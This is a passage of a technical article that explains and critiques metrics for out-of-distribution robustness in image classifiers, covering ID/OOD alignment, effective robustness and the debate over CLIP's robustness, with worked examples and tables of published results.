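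Boglioni and colleagues provide a real example. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on the MNLI dataset. Across these models, average accuracies on two of the OOD test sets, SNLI and RTE, have a correlation of 0.92. Their correlations with ID accuracy are 0.97 and 0.95, and the partial correlation between them, controlling for ID accuracy, is 0.01. The 0.92 is therefore no evidence that SNLI and RTE accuracy are connected beyond their shared relationship with ID accuracy, though seven models are too few to rule out such a connection.

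Boglioni and colleagues avoid comparing different models in this way because size and quality would also affect the scores. They instead report partial correlations across checkpoints of the same model, taken from three fine-tuning runs, and these had no consistent sign. Replacing the fitted curves with straight lines made little difference.

Some of this inconsistency could be noise. The models were fine-tuned on at most 128 examples, and the largest OPT model's accuracy on SNLI after training on MNLI had a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs. In the published results, the OPT models stayed within a few points of chance on two of the test sets, so there was little real variation to correlate. The study also covers only one task, and the pretraining data may have included some of the test sets. The results are a good reason to test on several OOD datasets, but they don't show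 that success on one is generally unrelated to success on another.

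## ID/OOD alignment as a product of two accuracies

The percentage retained ignores ID accuracy, and a correlation ignores how high either accuracy is. Harun and colleagues give these reasons for adding a third metric, ID/OOD alignment:

A = (α_id − c_id) × (α_ood − c_ood)

Here α_id is the network's accuracy on the ID test set, α_ood is the accuracy of its penultimate-layer probe on an OOD dataset, and c_id and c_ood are the chance accuracies on those two datasets. All four are expressed as fractions. For example, the ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes at 32 × 32 pixels without augmentation has an ID accuracy of 34.38%, and its probe scores 48.69% on the ten classes of STL-10, so A = (0.3438 − 0.01) × (0.4869 − 0.10) = 0.13.

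If either accuracy is close to chance, A is close to zero, however high the other is, so it is harder for a weak network to score well. With augmentation at 32 × 32 pixels, ViT-T beats VGGm-11 on the other two metrics despite its lower OOD accuracy, but its average alignment is 0.10 and VGGm-11's is 0.26.

### What the product rewards

A doesn't measure how close the ID and OOD accuracies are to each other, although Harun and colleagues write that a higher A means "greater alignment between ID and OOD accuracy". If there are so many classes that chance accuracy is almost zero, a model with 90% ID and 40% OOD accuracy has an A of 0.36, and so does a model with 60% on both. A model with 30% on both has an A of only 0.09, even though its two accuracies are equal.

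Writing x and y for the two chance-corrected accuracies makes it clearer what the product does measure:

xy = ((x + y) / 2)² − ((x − y) / 2)²

The product of the two accuracies equals the square of their average minus the square of half the gap between them. A gap lowers the score, but a higher average can make up for it. For the model with accuracies of 90% and 40%, the score is 0.65² − 0.25² = 0.36.

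Near-ties like this occur in the published results. Without augmentation at 32 × 32 pixels, VGGm-17 has an ID accuracy of 52.0% and an average OOD accuracy of 22.4%. ViT-T+, a deeper version of ViT-T, has an ID accuracy of 35.6% and an average OOD accuracy of 30.7%. Both have an alignment of 0.10, though anyone choosing features for a new task would prefer ViT-T+.

A high alignment score is more informative than a low one because neither corrected accuracy can be above 1, so each must be at least as large as their product. The highest average alignment that Harun and colleagues report for their networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes is 0.42, for VGGm-17 with augmentation at 224 × 224 pixels. That score alone shows that the network is at least 42 points above chance on the ID test and, on average, on the OOD datasets. The actual margins are about 85 and 50 points. ResNet-18 with the same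 resolution and augmentation has a higher OOD accuracy, 53.4% against 51.9%, but a slightly lower alignment, 0.41, because its ID accuracy is lower.

An extra point of OOD accuracy also adds more to A when ID accuracy is higher. Raising OOD accuracy from 30% to 40% adds 0.09 to A if the corrected ID accuracy is 90%, but only 0.04 if it is 40%.

### A rise caused by ID accuracy alone

The alignment score A can rise when OOD accuracy doesn't. When Harun and colleagues trained ViT-T without augmentation, increasing the image size from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels raised its average alignment from 0.11 to 0.18, while its average OOD accuracy fell slightly, from 32.32% to 31.98%.

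The ID accuracies account for the rise. They went from 36.48% to 62.50%, or from 0.355 to 0.615 after subtracting the 1% chance accuracy of 100 classes. Chance averages about 2.3% over the eight OOD datasets, so the corrected OOD accuracy went from 0.300 to 0.297. All eight products for a network contain the same ID factor, which means that the average alignment is just that factor times the average corrected OOD accuracy:

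- At 32 × 32 pixels, 0.355 × 0.300 = 0.11.
- At 224 × 224 pixels, 0.615 × 0.297 = 0.18.

If OOD accuracy hadn't changed at all, alignment would have risen very slightly more.

Accuracy fell further on some datasets than it did on average. On Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, it fell from 39.41% to 26.47%, yet alignment rose from 0.14 to 0.16. Alignment rose on all eight datasets, even though OOD accuracy fell on four of them.

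Because A is a product, its change always separates into two multipliers, one for each corrected accuracy. The table does this for ViT-T, for ViT-T+, and for the effect of augmentation on ResNet-18:

| Network and change | ID multiplier | OOD multiplier | Alignment multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-T, 32 to 224 pixels | 1.73 | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| ViT-T+, 32 to 224 pixels | 1.69 | 0.91 | 1.53 |
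| ResNet-18 at 32 pixels, adding augmentation | 1.46 | 2.23 | 3.26 |

Alignment rises by half for ViT-T+ even though its OOD accuracy drops from 30.65% to 27.98%. For ResNet-18, most of the increase comes from better OOD accuracy. The published alignment scores don't distinguish these cases, so a reader has to look up the ID accuracies too.

This is an odd property for a measure of OOD generalisation, because alignment multiplies by ID accuracy, the confounder that Taori and colleagues wanted to remove. If a training factor raises both corrected accuracies by 20%, their ratio doesn't change, but A rises by 44%. A rise in alignment is therefore weak evidence that a network generalises better to unfamiliar data. This matters when interpreting the effect of image resolution, the training factor with the largest estimated effect on alignment.

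### Class counts and scores below chance

The highest possible A is (1 − c_id) × (1 − c_ood), which depends on the number of classes. For a network trained on 100 classes, the maximum is 0.985 when the OOD dataset is CUB-200, which has 200 bird species, and 0.891 when it is STL-10, which has ten classes. If both tasks have two equally frequent classes, a perfect model scores 0.25, less than a model with 60% accuracy on two tasks with many classes.

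Dividing each corrected accuracy by its maximum, 1 − c, would give all scores a maximum of 1, but other differences in difficulty would remain, as they do with the chance-corrected ratio. The VGGm-17 network with an average alignment of 0.42 scores 0.64 on STL-10 and 0.18 on a dataset of 100 kinds of aircraft.

Difficulty on the ID side is a bigger problem when researchers change the training classes themselves. Harun and colleagues trained VGGm-11 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures divided among 10, 50 or 100 classes. The figures below average the results with and without augmentation. The last column divides alignment by the corrected ID accuracy, which gives a rough estimate of the corrected OOD accuracy:

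| Training classes | ID accuracy | OOD performance retained | Alignment | Estimated OOD accuracy above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 74% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 44% | 69% | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 30% | 80% | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Going from 50 to 100 classes lowers alignment, although OOD accuracy seems to stay about the same or rise slightly. Alignment falls because the networks with 100 classes had a harder ID test, with more classes to choose from and fewer training pictures of each. Networks trained on 100 classes are roughly three times as far above chance on the new datasets as those trained on 10, but their alignment is only a third higher.

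Scores below chance cause a different problem, because two negative numbers have a positive product. On a pair of two-class tasks, accuracies of 40% and 30% give (−0.1) × (−0.2) = 0.02, the same as accuracies of 60% and 70%. This should be rare, since a trained model seldom does worse than chance on ID data. OOD accuracy below chance is more plausible, for instance when a misleading cue reverses between training and test. A is then negative, and improving ID accuracy makes it more negative. With 40% OOD accuracy on two classes, a model with 70% ID accuracy scores −0.02 and one with 90% scores −0.04. Replacing any negative factor with zero would prevent both problems, but it would hide how far below chance the model fell.

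### The harmonic mean, the lower score and the pair

Other ways of combining two accuracies penalise an imbalance more heavily. The harmonic mean is 2xy / (x + y), which is the product divided by the ordinary average. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) uses it to evaluate classifiers on both the classes in their training data and classes specified only by a description, such as a list of attributes. The paper uses it instead of the ordinary average because a very high accuracy on the training classes can raise that average a lot on its own.

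*Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* (Niu and Zhang, 2021) reports the harmonic mean of ID and OOD accuracy for models that answer questions about pictures. In its OOD dataset, the common answers change between training and test. Most questions about which sport a picture shows have the answer "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. Several earlier methods discouraged models from guessing the common answer, which raised OOD accuracy but greatly lowered ID accuracy. A combined score makes sense because the aim is to do well in both settings without knowing in advance which one will apply.

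A stricter option is to report only the lower of the two accuracies. The table compares these scores for three invented models, again with chance close to zero:

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Ordinary average | Product | Harmonic mean | Lower score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

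The first two models have the same product, but the balanced one has a higher harmonic mean. The third model beats the balanced one on both measures, but not on the lower of the two accuracies.

The harmonic mean doesn't solve the problem with ViT-T. Calculated from the model's corrected accuracies, it rises from 0.33 to 0.40 as resolution increases, again because of ID accuracy. The lower of the two accuracies hardly changes, from 0.300 to 0.297, because at both resolutions it is the average OOD accuracy. But if OOD accuracy is always the lower one, one can report it alone instead of a combined metric. With new labels, the lower score may instead be the ID accuracy. At 32 × 32 pixels, for example, the same ViT-T scores 36% on its ID test and 61% on STL-10.

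Reporting both accuracies avoids these problems. Teney and colleagues advise against using a single metric to develop models, especially one that can't show a necessary trade-off, and suggest tracking performance on several distributions. They were criticising reliance on ID accuracy, but the criticism also applies to a product of the two accuracies. No formula is needed to choose a model that is better on both tests, and when each model is better on one test, the choice depends on how the model will be used.

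Sometimes that can be calculated. Suppose the labels are unchanged and a share w of future images will resemble the OOD test set, while the rest resemble the ID one. The expected accuracy is

(1 − w) × α_id + w × α_ood

The model with 90% ID and 40% OOD accuracy is then better than the one with 60% on both if fewer than 60% of future images are OOD, and worse if more are. Alignment gives the two models the same score whatever the share of OOD images.

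A single number is still convenient for sorting a large collection of networks or summarising hundreds of experiments, which is how Harun and colleagues use alignment. It works reasonably well for this if the ID task stays fixed and both accuracies appear next to it. A reader can't recover the two accuracies from the product alone.

### Other meanings of "alignment"

Research on human and machine vision uses "alignment" for the similarity between the mistakes that people and models make. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, measures this with error consistency:

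κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected from their accuracies if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 images right. Then e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they fail on the same 20 images, κ is 1. If they fail on 20 different images each, o is 0.60 and κ is −0.25. The accuracies are identical in both cases, so no formula based on accuracy alone could tell them apart.

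Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, also measure how often a person and a model choose the same label when both are wrong. On moderately distorted images, they found that people's errors were more consistent with other people's than with any group of models'. The paper uses "OOD" differently too, ranking distortions by how much they reduce human accuracy rather than by how far the images are from a model's training data. One reason is that dividing by a reference network's errors, as mean corruption error does, ties the scale to that network's peculiarities.

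In AI safety, alignment usually means that an AI system's goals or behaviour agree with what people intend. ID/OOD alignment doesn't measure this. A classifier could score highly on it while making mistakes no person would make, or doing a task nobody wanted done.

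## Effective robustness and the choice of ID test set

ID/OOD alignment rewards a model for high ID accuracy. Effective robustness subtracts the OOD accuracy that one would expect from a model's ID accuracy, and keeps what is left over. Taori and colleagues introduced it to remove ID accuracy as a confounder. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a set of baseline models, usually ordinary ones with no special measures for robustness.
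2. Measure the ID and OOD accuracy of each and take the logit of both.
3. Fit a straight line, logit(OOD accuracy) = w × logit(ID accuracy) + b.
4. Put the ID accuracy of the model f under study into this line and convert the result back to a percentage. This is its expected OOD accuracy, β(acc_id(f)).
5. Subtract the expected OOD accuracy from the actual one:

ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc_id(f))

This ρ is unrelated to the correlation coefficient. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, meaning it loses as much accuracy out of distribution as ordinary models do. People are about equally accurate on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set, so an ideal classifier would lie well above the line.

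Taori and colleagues pair this with relative robustness, which compares a model f' that has had some intervention with the same model f without it:

τ(f') = acc_ood(f') − acc_ood(f)

The two can have opposite signs. Suppose the line fitted to the baseline models has w = 1 and b = −0.693, which halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% ID accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so its expected odds on the new data are 2 to 1, an accuracy of 66.7%.

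| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | ρ | τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f, without the intervention | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | |
| f', with the intervention | 75% | 64.0% | 60.0% | +4.0 | −2.7 |

The intervention lifts the model above the trend, but anyone who needs accurate labels for the new data should keep the original.

For this reason, Taori and colleagues require a useful intervention to have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. Relative robustness alone would reward any change that makes a model a better classifier, such as adding layers, while effective robustness can increase even when a change makes the model worse. Suppose f answered half of its questions at random, with so many classes that guesses were almost never right. Its accuracies would fall to 40% and 33.3%. The line predicts 25% for a model with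 40% ID accuracy, so ρ would be +8.3, twice the value for f'. This happens because random guessing reduces both accuracies in proportion, while the OOD accuracy predicted by the baseline falls faster. The intervention would still fail the requirement because τ would be −33.3.

### What 204 ImageNet models showed

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions, and fitted β to the 78 classifiers trained only on the standard ImageNet training set without a robustness intervention. The line fitted ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly (r² of 1.00) and ObjectNet well (0.95).

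Most interventions did not improve accuracy under natural shifts beyond what the models' ID accuracy predicted. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions on ImageNet-V2 were trained on much more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5. More data did not always help, though, and a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2. The gains were also small compared with the remaining loss in accuracy. The most accurate model in the study, an EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, where the trend predicted a loss of 8.6.

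Effective and relative robustness had opposite signs most clearly on video frames. In ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a model gets credit only if it correctly labels the hardest of several nearly identical neighbouring frames. ResNet-50 networks with adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes) had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. They lost less accuracy between frames than expected, but still did worse on the hardest frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. In another test, on single frames from YouTube videos, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had an effective robustness of 5.4 and a relative robustness of 6.3, but such gains weren't consistent across other natural shifts.

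Robustness to artificial damage was a poor predictor of robustness in general. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with average accuracy on corrupted images and −0.05 with accuracy under adversarial attack. One network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1% of its accuracy when saturation was changed, while an ordinary network lost 12%. Between video frames, however, the first network lost 18% and the ordinary one 19%.

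No model in the main comparison had both high effective robustness and high relative robustness. The closest result was on ImageNet-R, a test set added later that contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. On this set, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points.

### Baseline models, scales and extrapolation

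An effective robustness score depends on the models used to fit the baseline β. If these include unusually robust models, the line rises and every other model's score falls. Taori and colleagues therefore leave models with a robustness intervention or extra data out of the fit. Smaller studies seldom have enough models to do this.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of vision transformers, fitted the ID/OOD trend to different selections of its own 24 models, whose ID accuracies ranged from 82.5% to 89.3%. In every usable fit, later distilled checkpoints (distillation trains one network to imitate another) had lower effective robustness, but the strength of the correlation varied from −0.56 to −0.85. Dividing OOD by ID accuracy gave a correlation of the opposite sign. The paper describes the fits only as a sensitivity check, because models so close together in ID accuracy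 don't determine a line reliably.

Effective robustness can also be assessed without a separate baseline. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests whether larger networks are more robust by computing the partial correlation between model size and OOD accuracy, controlling for ID accuracy. Larger models in the DeiT3 family lost less accuracy under shift, but the partial correlation was −0.36, so their better ID accuracy accounts for the improvement. This method still assumes a linear trend, which is estimated from the models under study.

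The choice of scale for fitting the line matters most at the ends of the accuracy range. Taori and colleagues chose the logit scale because it gave the best fit, while Miller and colleagues used the probit. The table below shows lines fitted on three scales to just two of the models that Recht and colleagues tested, AlexNet (56.5% on ImageNet, 44.0% on ImageNet-V2) and ResNet-152 (78.3% and 67.0%). A real baseline would use many more models, but two are enough to show the effect of the scale.

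| ImageNet accuracy | Expected accuracy, no transform | Expected accuracy, probit | Expected accuracy, logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 58.2% | 57.7% | 57.5% |
| 88.3% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 80.1% |

At ImageNet accuracies between those of the two models, the predictions differ by less than a point, but ten points above the better model they differ by 2.5. The EfficientNet with 300 million extra images scored 88.3% on ImageNet and about 80.8% on ImageNet-V2, so its effective robustness would be 3.2, 1.1 or 0.7 points depending on the scale, compared with 1.1 from the full logit fit. Its ImageNet accuracy was higher than that of any baseline model, so even the full fit was an extrapolation. This is a weakness because the models people most want to evaluate are often the most accurate so far.

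Sometimes no single line fits the data on any of these scales. ImageNet-A contains only images that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while for more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50. A single line through all the models would have made the bend look like a difference in robustness between weak and strong models.

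The subtraction can also be done on different scales. Taori and colleagues fit β to logits but subtract ordinary percentages, so a model two points above the trend gets the same score whether its accuracy is near 50% or near 100%. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* subtracts probits instead, so its scores are not in percentage points.

### The case for CLIP's robustness

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) seemed far more robust than any model in the 204-model study. It consists of an image network and a text network trained together on pictures and their captions, so that a picture and its caption get similar features. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a teapot", and CLIP picks the class whose caption best matches the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

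Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible causes of this difference: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions used in training, the captions used in testing, and CLIP's training objective. Size was already an unlikely cause, because earlier work had found that training on random subsets of the same data lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

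"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness. It recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then compared CLIP models trained on the pictures with this text to ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures with class labels. On most of the shifts, the two kinds of model fell on roughly the same line of OOD against ID accuracy, and neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models.

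Fang and colleagues next changed the images and kept language to a minimum. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP has high effective robustness when trained on it. They took a network trained on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 11% of them whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the OOD test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

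In more than a hundred trials, changing the captions at test time sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect, as in the example of f above. Networks trained on ImageNet with objectives like CLIP's showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training images are the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that language matters indirectly, because captions make it easy to collect varied pictures without labelling them by hand.

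The controlled comparisons are strong evidence that captions alone don't produce the effect. But all these scores use ImageNet as the ID test set, and ImageNet isn't in-distribution for a model trained on YFCC or on OpenAI's data.

### A reversal with a second ID test set

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using an ID test set drawn from YFCC instead of ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test set. The ID test set contains 22,550 held-out images, labelled automatically by matching users' tags with ImageNet class names.

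With ImageNet as the ID test set, the line for the YFCC models lay above the line for the ImageNet models, except at very low accuracies, so YFCC training seemed to give more robustness. When the ID test set was YFCC instead, with the same models and the same OOD scores, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher, so ImageNet training seemed to give more robustness.

For example, suppose two models both score 50% on the OOD test. Model A, trained on ImageNet, scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on YFCC, while model B, trained on YFCC, scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on YFCC. If ImageNet models follow a line with slope w = 1 through A, the line predicts 30% OOD accuracy for a model with 50% ImageNet accuracy, so B appears 20 points more robust than expected. If YFCC is the ID test set instead, and YFCC models follow a line with the same slope through B, A appears 20 points more robust than expected.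 Each model looks robust when the ID test set is less familiar to it than to the models it is compared with, because its low ID score lowers its predicted OOD accuracy.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets,

β(x, y) = expit(w_x × logit(x) + w_y × logit(y) + b)

where expit is the inverse of the logit and converts the result back into an accuracy. The line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is again the actual OOD accuracy minus the predicted one. With equal weights on the two logits and a suitable b, this formula predicts 50% for both A and B, so neither has any effective robustness.

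Fitting a plane requires models with many combinations of the two accuracies. Shi and colleagues trained networks on between 5% and 50% of each dataset, and on mixtures of two datasets in various proportions, then fitted the plane to all the models together. They did this for three pairs of datasets: CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, ImageNet with YFCC, and ImageNet with LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. The table gives average effective robustness in percentage points. The single ID test set is CIFAR-10 in the first two rows and ImageNet in the others.

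| Training data | OOD test | One ID test set | Two ID test sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10.2 | 3.91 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet | CINIC-10 | 2.77 | −0.52 |
| YFCC | Average of four | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| LAION | ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| LAION | Average of four | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The first row shows that a line can have a high R² and still be systematically off for one group of models. With one ID test set, R² for CIFAR-10.2 was 0.981, yet the ImageNet models averaged 3.91 points above the line. Where LAION was involved, the single line often had a clearly poor fit. On ImageNet-R, its R² was 0.216, and the plane raised this to 0.982.

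Part of the improvement is automatic. Adding a second predictor to a least-squares fit can't lower R² on the same models, and fitting all the groups together makes their average residual zero on the logit scale. But with more than a hundred models, adding one predictor wouldn't raise R² from 0.216 to 0.982 unless that predictor were informative.

### What became of CLIP's advantage

A better test is to apply the plane to models that were not used to fit it. Shi and colleagues did this with CLIP models that other groups had trained and with some of their own that they had fine-tuned on ImageNet.

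| Models with LAION pretraining | One ID test set | Two ID test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | 22.6 | 1.3 |
| CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning | −1.3 | 2.0 |
| CLIP after WiSE-FT | 8.3 | 4.7 |

These are averages over four OOD test sets. For zero-shot OpenCLIP, the average advantage falls from 22.6 points to 1.3. That average makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it combines 7.5 points on ImageNet-R with about −1.3 on both the sketches and ObjectNet. Still, the ImageNet-R figure was 39.8 with a single ID test set. The remaining 7.5 points could be real robustness or a failure of extrapolation, since these OpenCLIP models were trained on 400 million images and the LAION models used to fit the plane on at most 15 million.

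WiSE-FT, which averages a network's weights before and after fine-tuning, keeps more of its advantage, including 10.2 points on sketches. Shi and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because it is unclear what the training distribution of an averaged network is. For ordinary fine-tuning, the plane's predictions on sketches were off by an average of 7.5 points, compared with 4.8 for the line's.

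Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. They agree with Fang and colleagues on most of the facts. Both groups find that models trained on YFCC do better on shifted images than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, and both attribute this to the training data. They disagree about whether to call it robustness. Fang and colleagues do, and see it as a reason to work on better datasets. Shi and colleagues argue that these models are simply more accurate on a second ID test set, and that the two ID accuracies together predict their OOD accuracy.

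The plane can't settle this disagreement. A model's YFCC accuracy, relative to its ImageNet accuracy, largely reflects which dataset it was trained on. If YFCC training did make models more robust, in any sense of the word, the fit could absorb that benefit into the weight w_y and leave a residual near zero. Such a residual shows that the second ID score is enough to predict the advantage, but it doesn't rule out an advantage. Someone who needs to label sketches would still do better with a CLIP model than with an ImageNet classifier of equal ImageNet accuracy.

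The reversal does establish that a score based on ImageNet alone can't show that CLIP's training method is more robust than the standard one. Showing that would require training both methods on the same images. Fang and colleagues made this comparison with their captioned ImageNet pictures and found no advantage for CLIP's method.

### Limits of two ID test sets

The remedy works only if we know what data each model was trained on and can build a matching test set. It also assumes that the two ID distributions are much closer to each other than to the OOD distribution. This assumption is reasonable when the OOD test set consists of sketches, because ImageNet, YFCC and LAION all consist mostly of pictures from the web. It is less obviously true for ImageNet-V2, which Recht and colleagues collected to be as close to ImageNet as possible.

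Large training sets may also contain images like those in the OOD tests. Taori and colleagues had already warned that collections of social-media images could include the paintings and drawings that ImageNet lacks. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-R because its training data included similar images. No choice of baseline corrects for this, because the test set is no longer OOD for that model.

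In principle, the method extends to three or more training sets by adding one logit for each extra set, but Shi and colleagues note that a good fit would take many more trained models. They also advise against replacing the single-test score when all the models share one training set, since the two scores can rank models differently. They measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-10.1, but −0.49 for LAION models tested on ImageNet-V2 with LAION as the single ID test.

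### Test sets with different classes

The ID and OOD test sets also need to cover the same classes. Taori and colleagues ensured this by restricting the ImageNet test set to the classes in each OOD set. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when the classes differ. Its benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, fine-tunes a pretrained model separately on each of eight shifted versions of ImageNet and tests each fine-tuned model on the other seven.

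Their main score is average relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the other seven datasets. They also calculated effective robustness, with the fine-tuning dataset as the ID test. All 27 averages, for nine fine-tuning methods and three pretrained models, were negative. The figures below are for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet:

| Fine-tuning method | Relative robustness | Effective robustness |
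| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +2.8 | −17.6 |
| LoRA | +2.6 | −3.7 |
| Averaging the weights of several versions | +4.8 | −12.7 |

Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the label sets. ImageNet-R has 200 classes and ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000, so a model fine-tuned on ImageNet-R can become very accurate on its 200 classes without getting better at the other 800. A trend that predicts ImageNet-Sketch accuracy from ImageNet-R accuracy will then give too high a prediction.

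A second cause is probably that fine-tuning raises accuracy most on the dataset used as the ID test, which also raises the expected OOD accuracy. This would explain why LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, has the best effective robustness for all three pretrained models. It learned little from the fine-tuning data, so its expected OOD accuracy rose little. On relative robustness, it ranked seventh of the nine methods for the model in the table.

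The paper calls this measure effective robustness *improvement*, but its formula contains only the fine-tuned model's accuracies and the baseline, with no term for the model before fine-tuning. The −12.7 therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning made the model less robust. The +4.8 shows that the model's accuracy on the other datasets went up.

### Models with undisclosed training data

Companies have not disclosed the training data for many of the most widely used models, so outsiders cannot tell which test set is ID. Recent evaluations of these models have relied on simpler measures.

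Hwang and colleagues include CLIP models that OpenAI trained on 400 million images it hasn't released. Relative robustness can still be measured for these models, because it only requires comparing the same model before and after a change. After ordinary fine-tuning, one of them lost an average of 38.0 points on the other datasets. With a different optimiser and a much smaller learning rate it lost only 5.7, so much of the loss came from the training recipe. Such a comparison can show whether fine-tuning did harm, but a buyer can't use it to judge which of two companies' models is more robust.

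*MMDT* (2025), a set of safety and reliability tests for models that handle both text and images, reports accuracy on shifted images and the drop from accuracy on unshifted ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy under shift, 51.68%, after a drop of 16%. CogVLM, an openly available model, scored 51.26% after a drop of 7.5%. The paper describes their robustness as comparable, which is right if robustness means accuracy on the shifted images, but CogVLM is clearly more robust if it means a smaller drop.

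Effective robustness was designed for cases like this, because GPT-4o started from a higher accuracy. A trend fitted to the unshifted and shifted scores of many models could show how large a drop to expect from there. But the result would depend on how familiar the unshifted images were to each model. And if GPT-4o's training data included many blurred photographs or Van Gogh-style pictures, two of the kinds of image in the test, the shifted images weren't OOD for it either.

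## How normalisation hid the effect of image resolution

When Harun and colleagues trained networks on images of 224 × 224 pixels instead of 32 × 32, the percentage of OOD performance retained rose only a little on average, while ID/OOD alignment rose a lot. They think that dividing by the best layer's accuracy to calculate this percentage obscured the benefit of higher resolution. The accuracies they published for each network show that the division hid the benefit in some networks but not in others. The average rise was small partly because large losses in some networks offset large gains in others.

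### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk and colleagues found that deep networks trained to classify images split into two parts. The early layers, which they call the extractor, build features in which a linear probe can separate the classes. The later layers, the tunnel, add little ID accuracy and mainly compress those features. Features of images in the same class move closer together, the class centres move apart, and the number of directions in which the features vary drops to roughly the number of classes. This doesn't hurt accuracy on the original task, but it removes differences within a class that may be useful for a new task.

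They placed the start of the tunnel at the first layer whose ID probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% in a stricter version. In VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, both thresholds gave layer 7 of 19. In ResNet-34, they gave layers 20 and 29 of 34, so the tunnel's length can depend heavily on the threshold. Adding layers to a simple network lengthened the tunnel without moving its start, and networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels.

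Harun and colleagues objected that this definition ignores OOD accuracy, even though the tunnel effect is defined partly by a loss of OOD accuracy. In a VGGm-17 network they trained on 32-pixel images, ID accuracy reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, but OOD accuracy began to fall at layer 9. They therefore start the tunnel at the layer with the highest OOD probe accuracy and measure its strength by the share of that accuracy left at the penultimate layer.

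The two groups also disagree about what tunnel layers learn. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they took the network saved after the first task and replaced its tunnel with the one from after the second, accuracy on the first five classes hardly changed (92.0% before, 92.5% after). Harun and colleagues did the same with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell from 64.0% to 37.6%. The later layers of that network had therefore learned something specific to their task.

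### Comparing the training factors

Harun and colleagues trained 64 networks, 52 of them on ImageNet images from up to 100 classes, eight on CIFAR-100 and four on CIFAR-10. The networks came from three families. VGG and ResNet are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and ViT is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches. Each architecture had the same number of parameters at every resolution. The 8,604 probes gave one value of each metric for each network on each of the eight OOD datasets, or 512 values per metric.

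To isolate a factor, they compared pairs of results that differed in that factor and were otherwise matched. They measured the size of each difference with Cliff's delta, which compares every value in one group with every value in the other:

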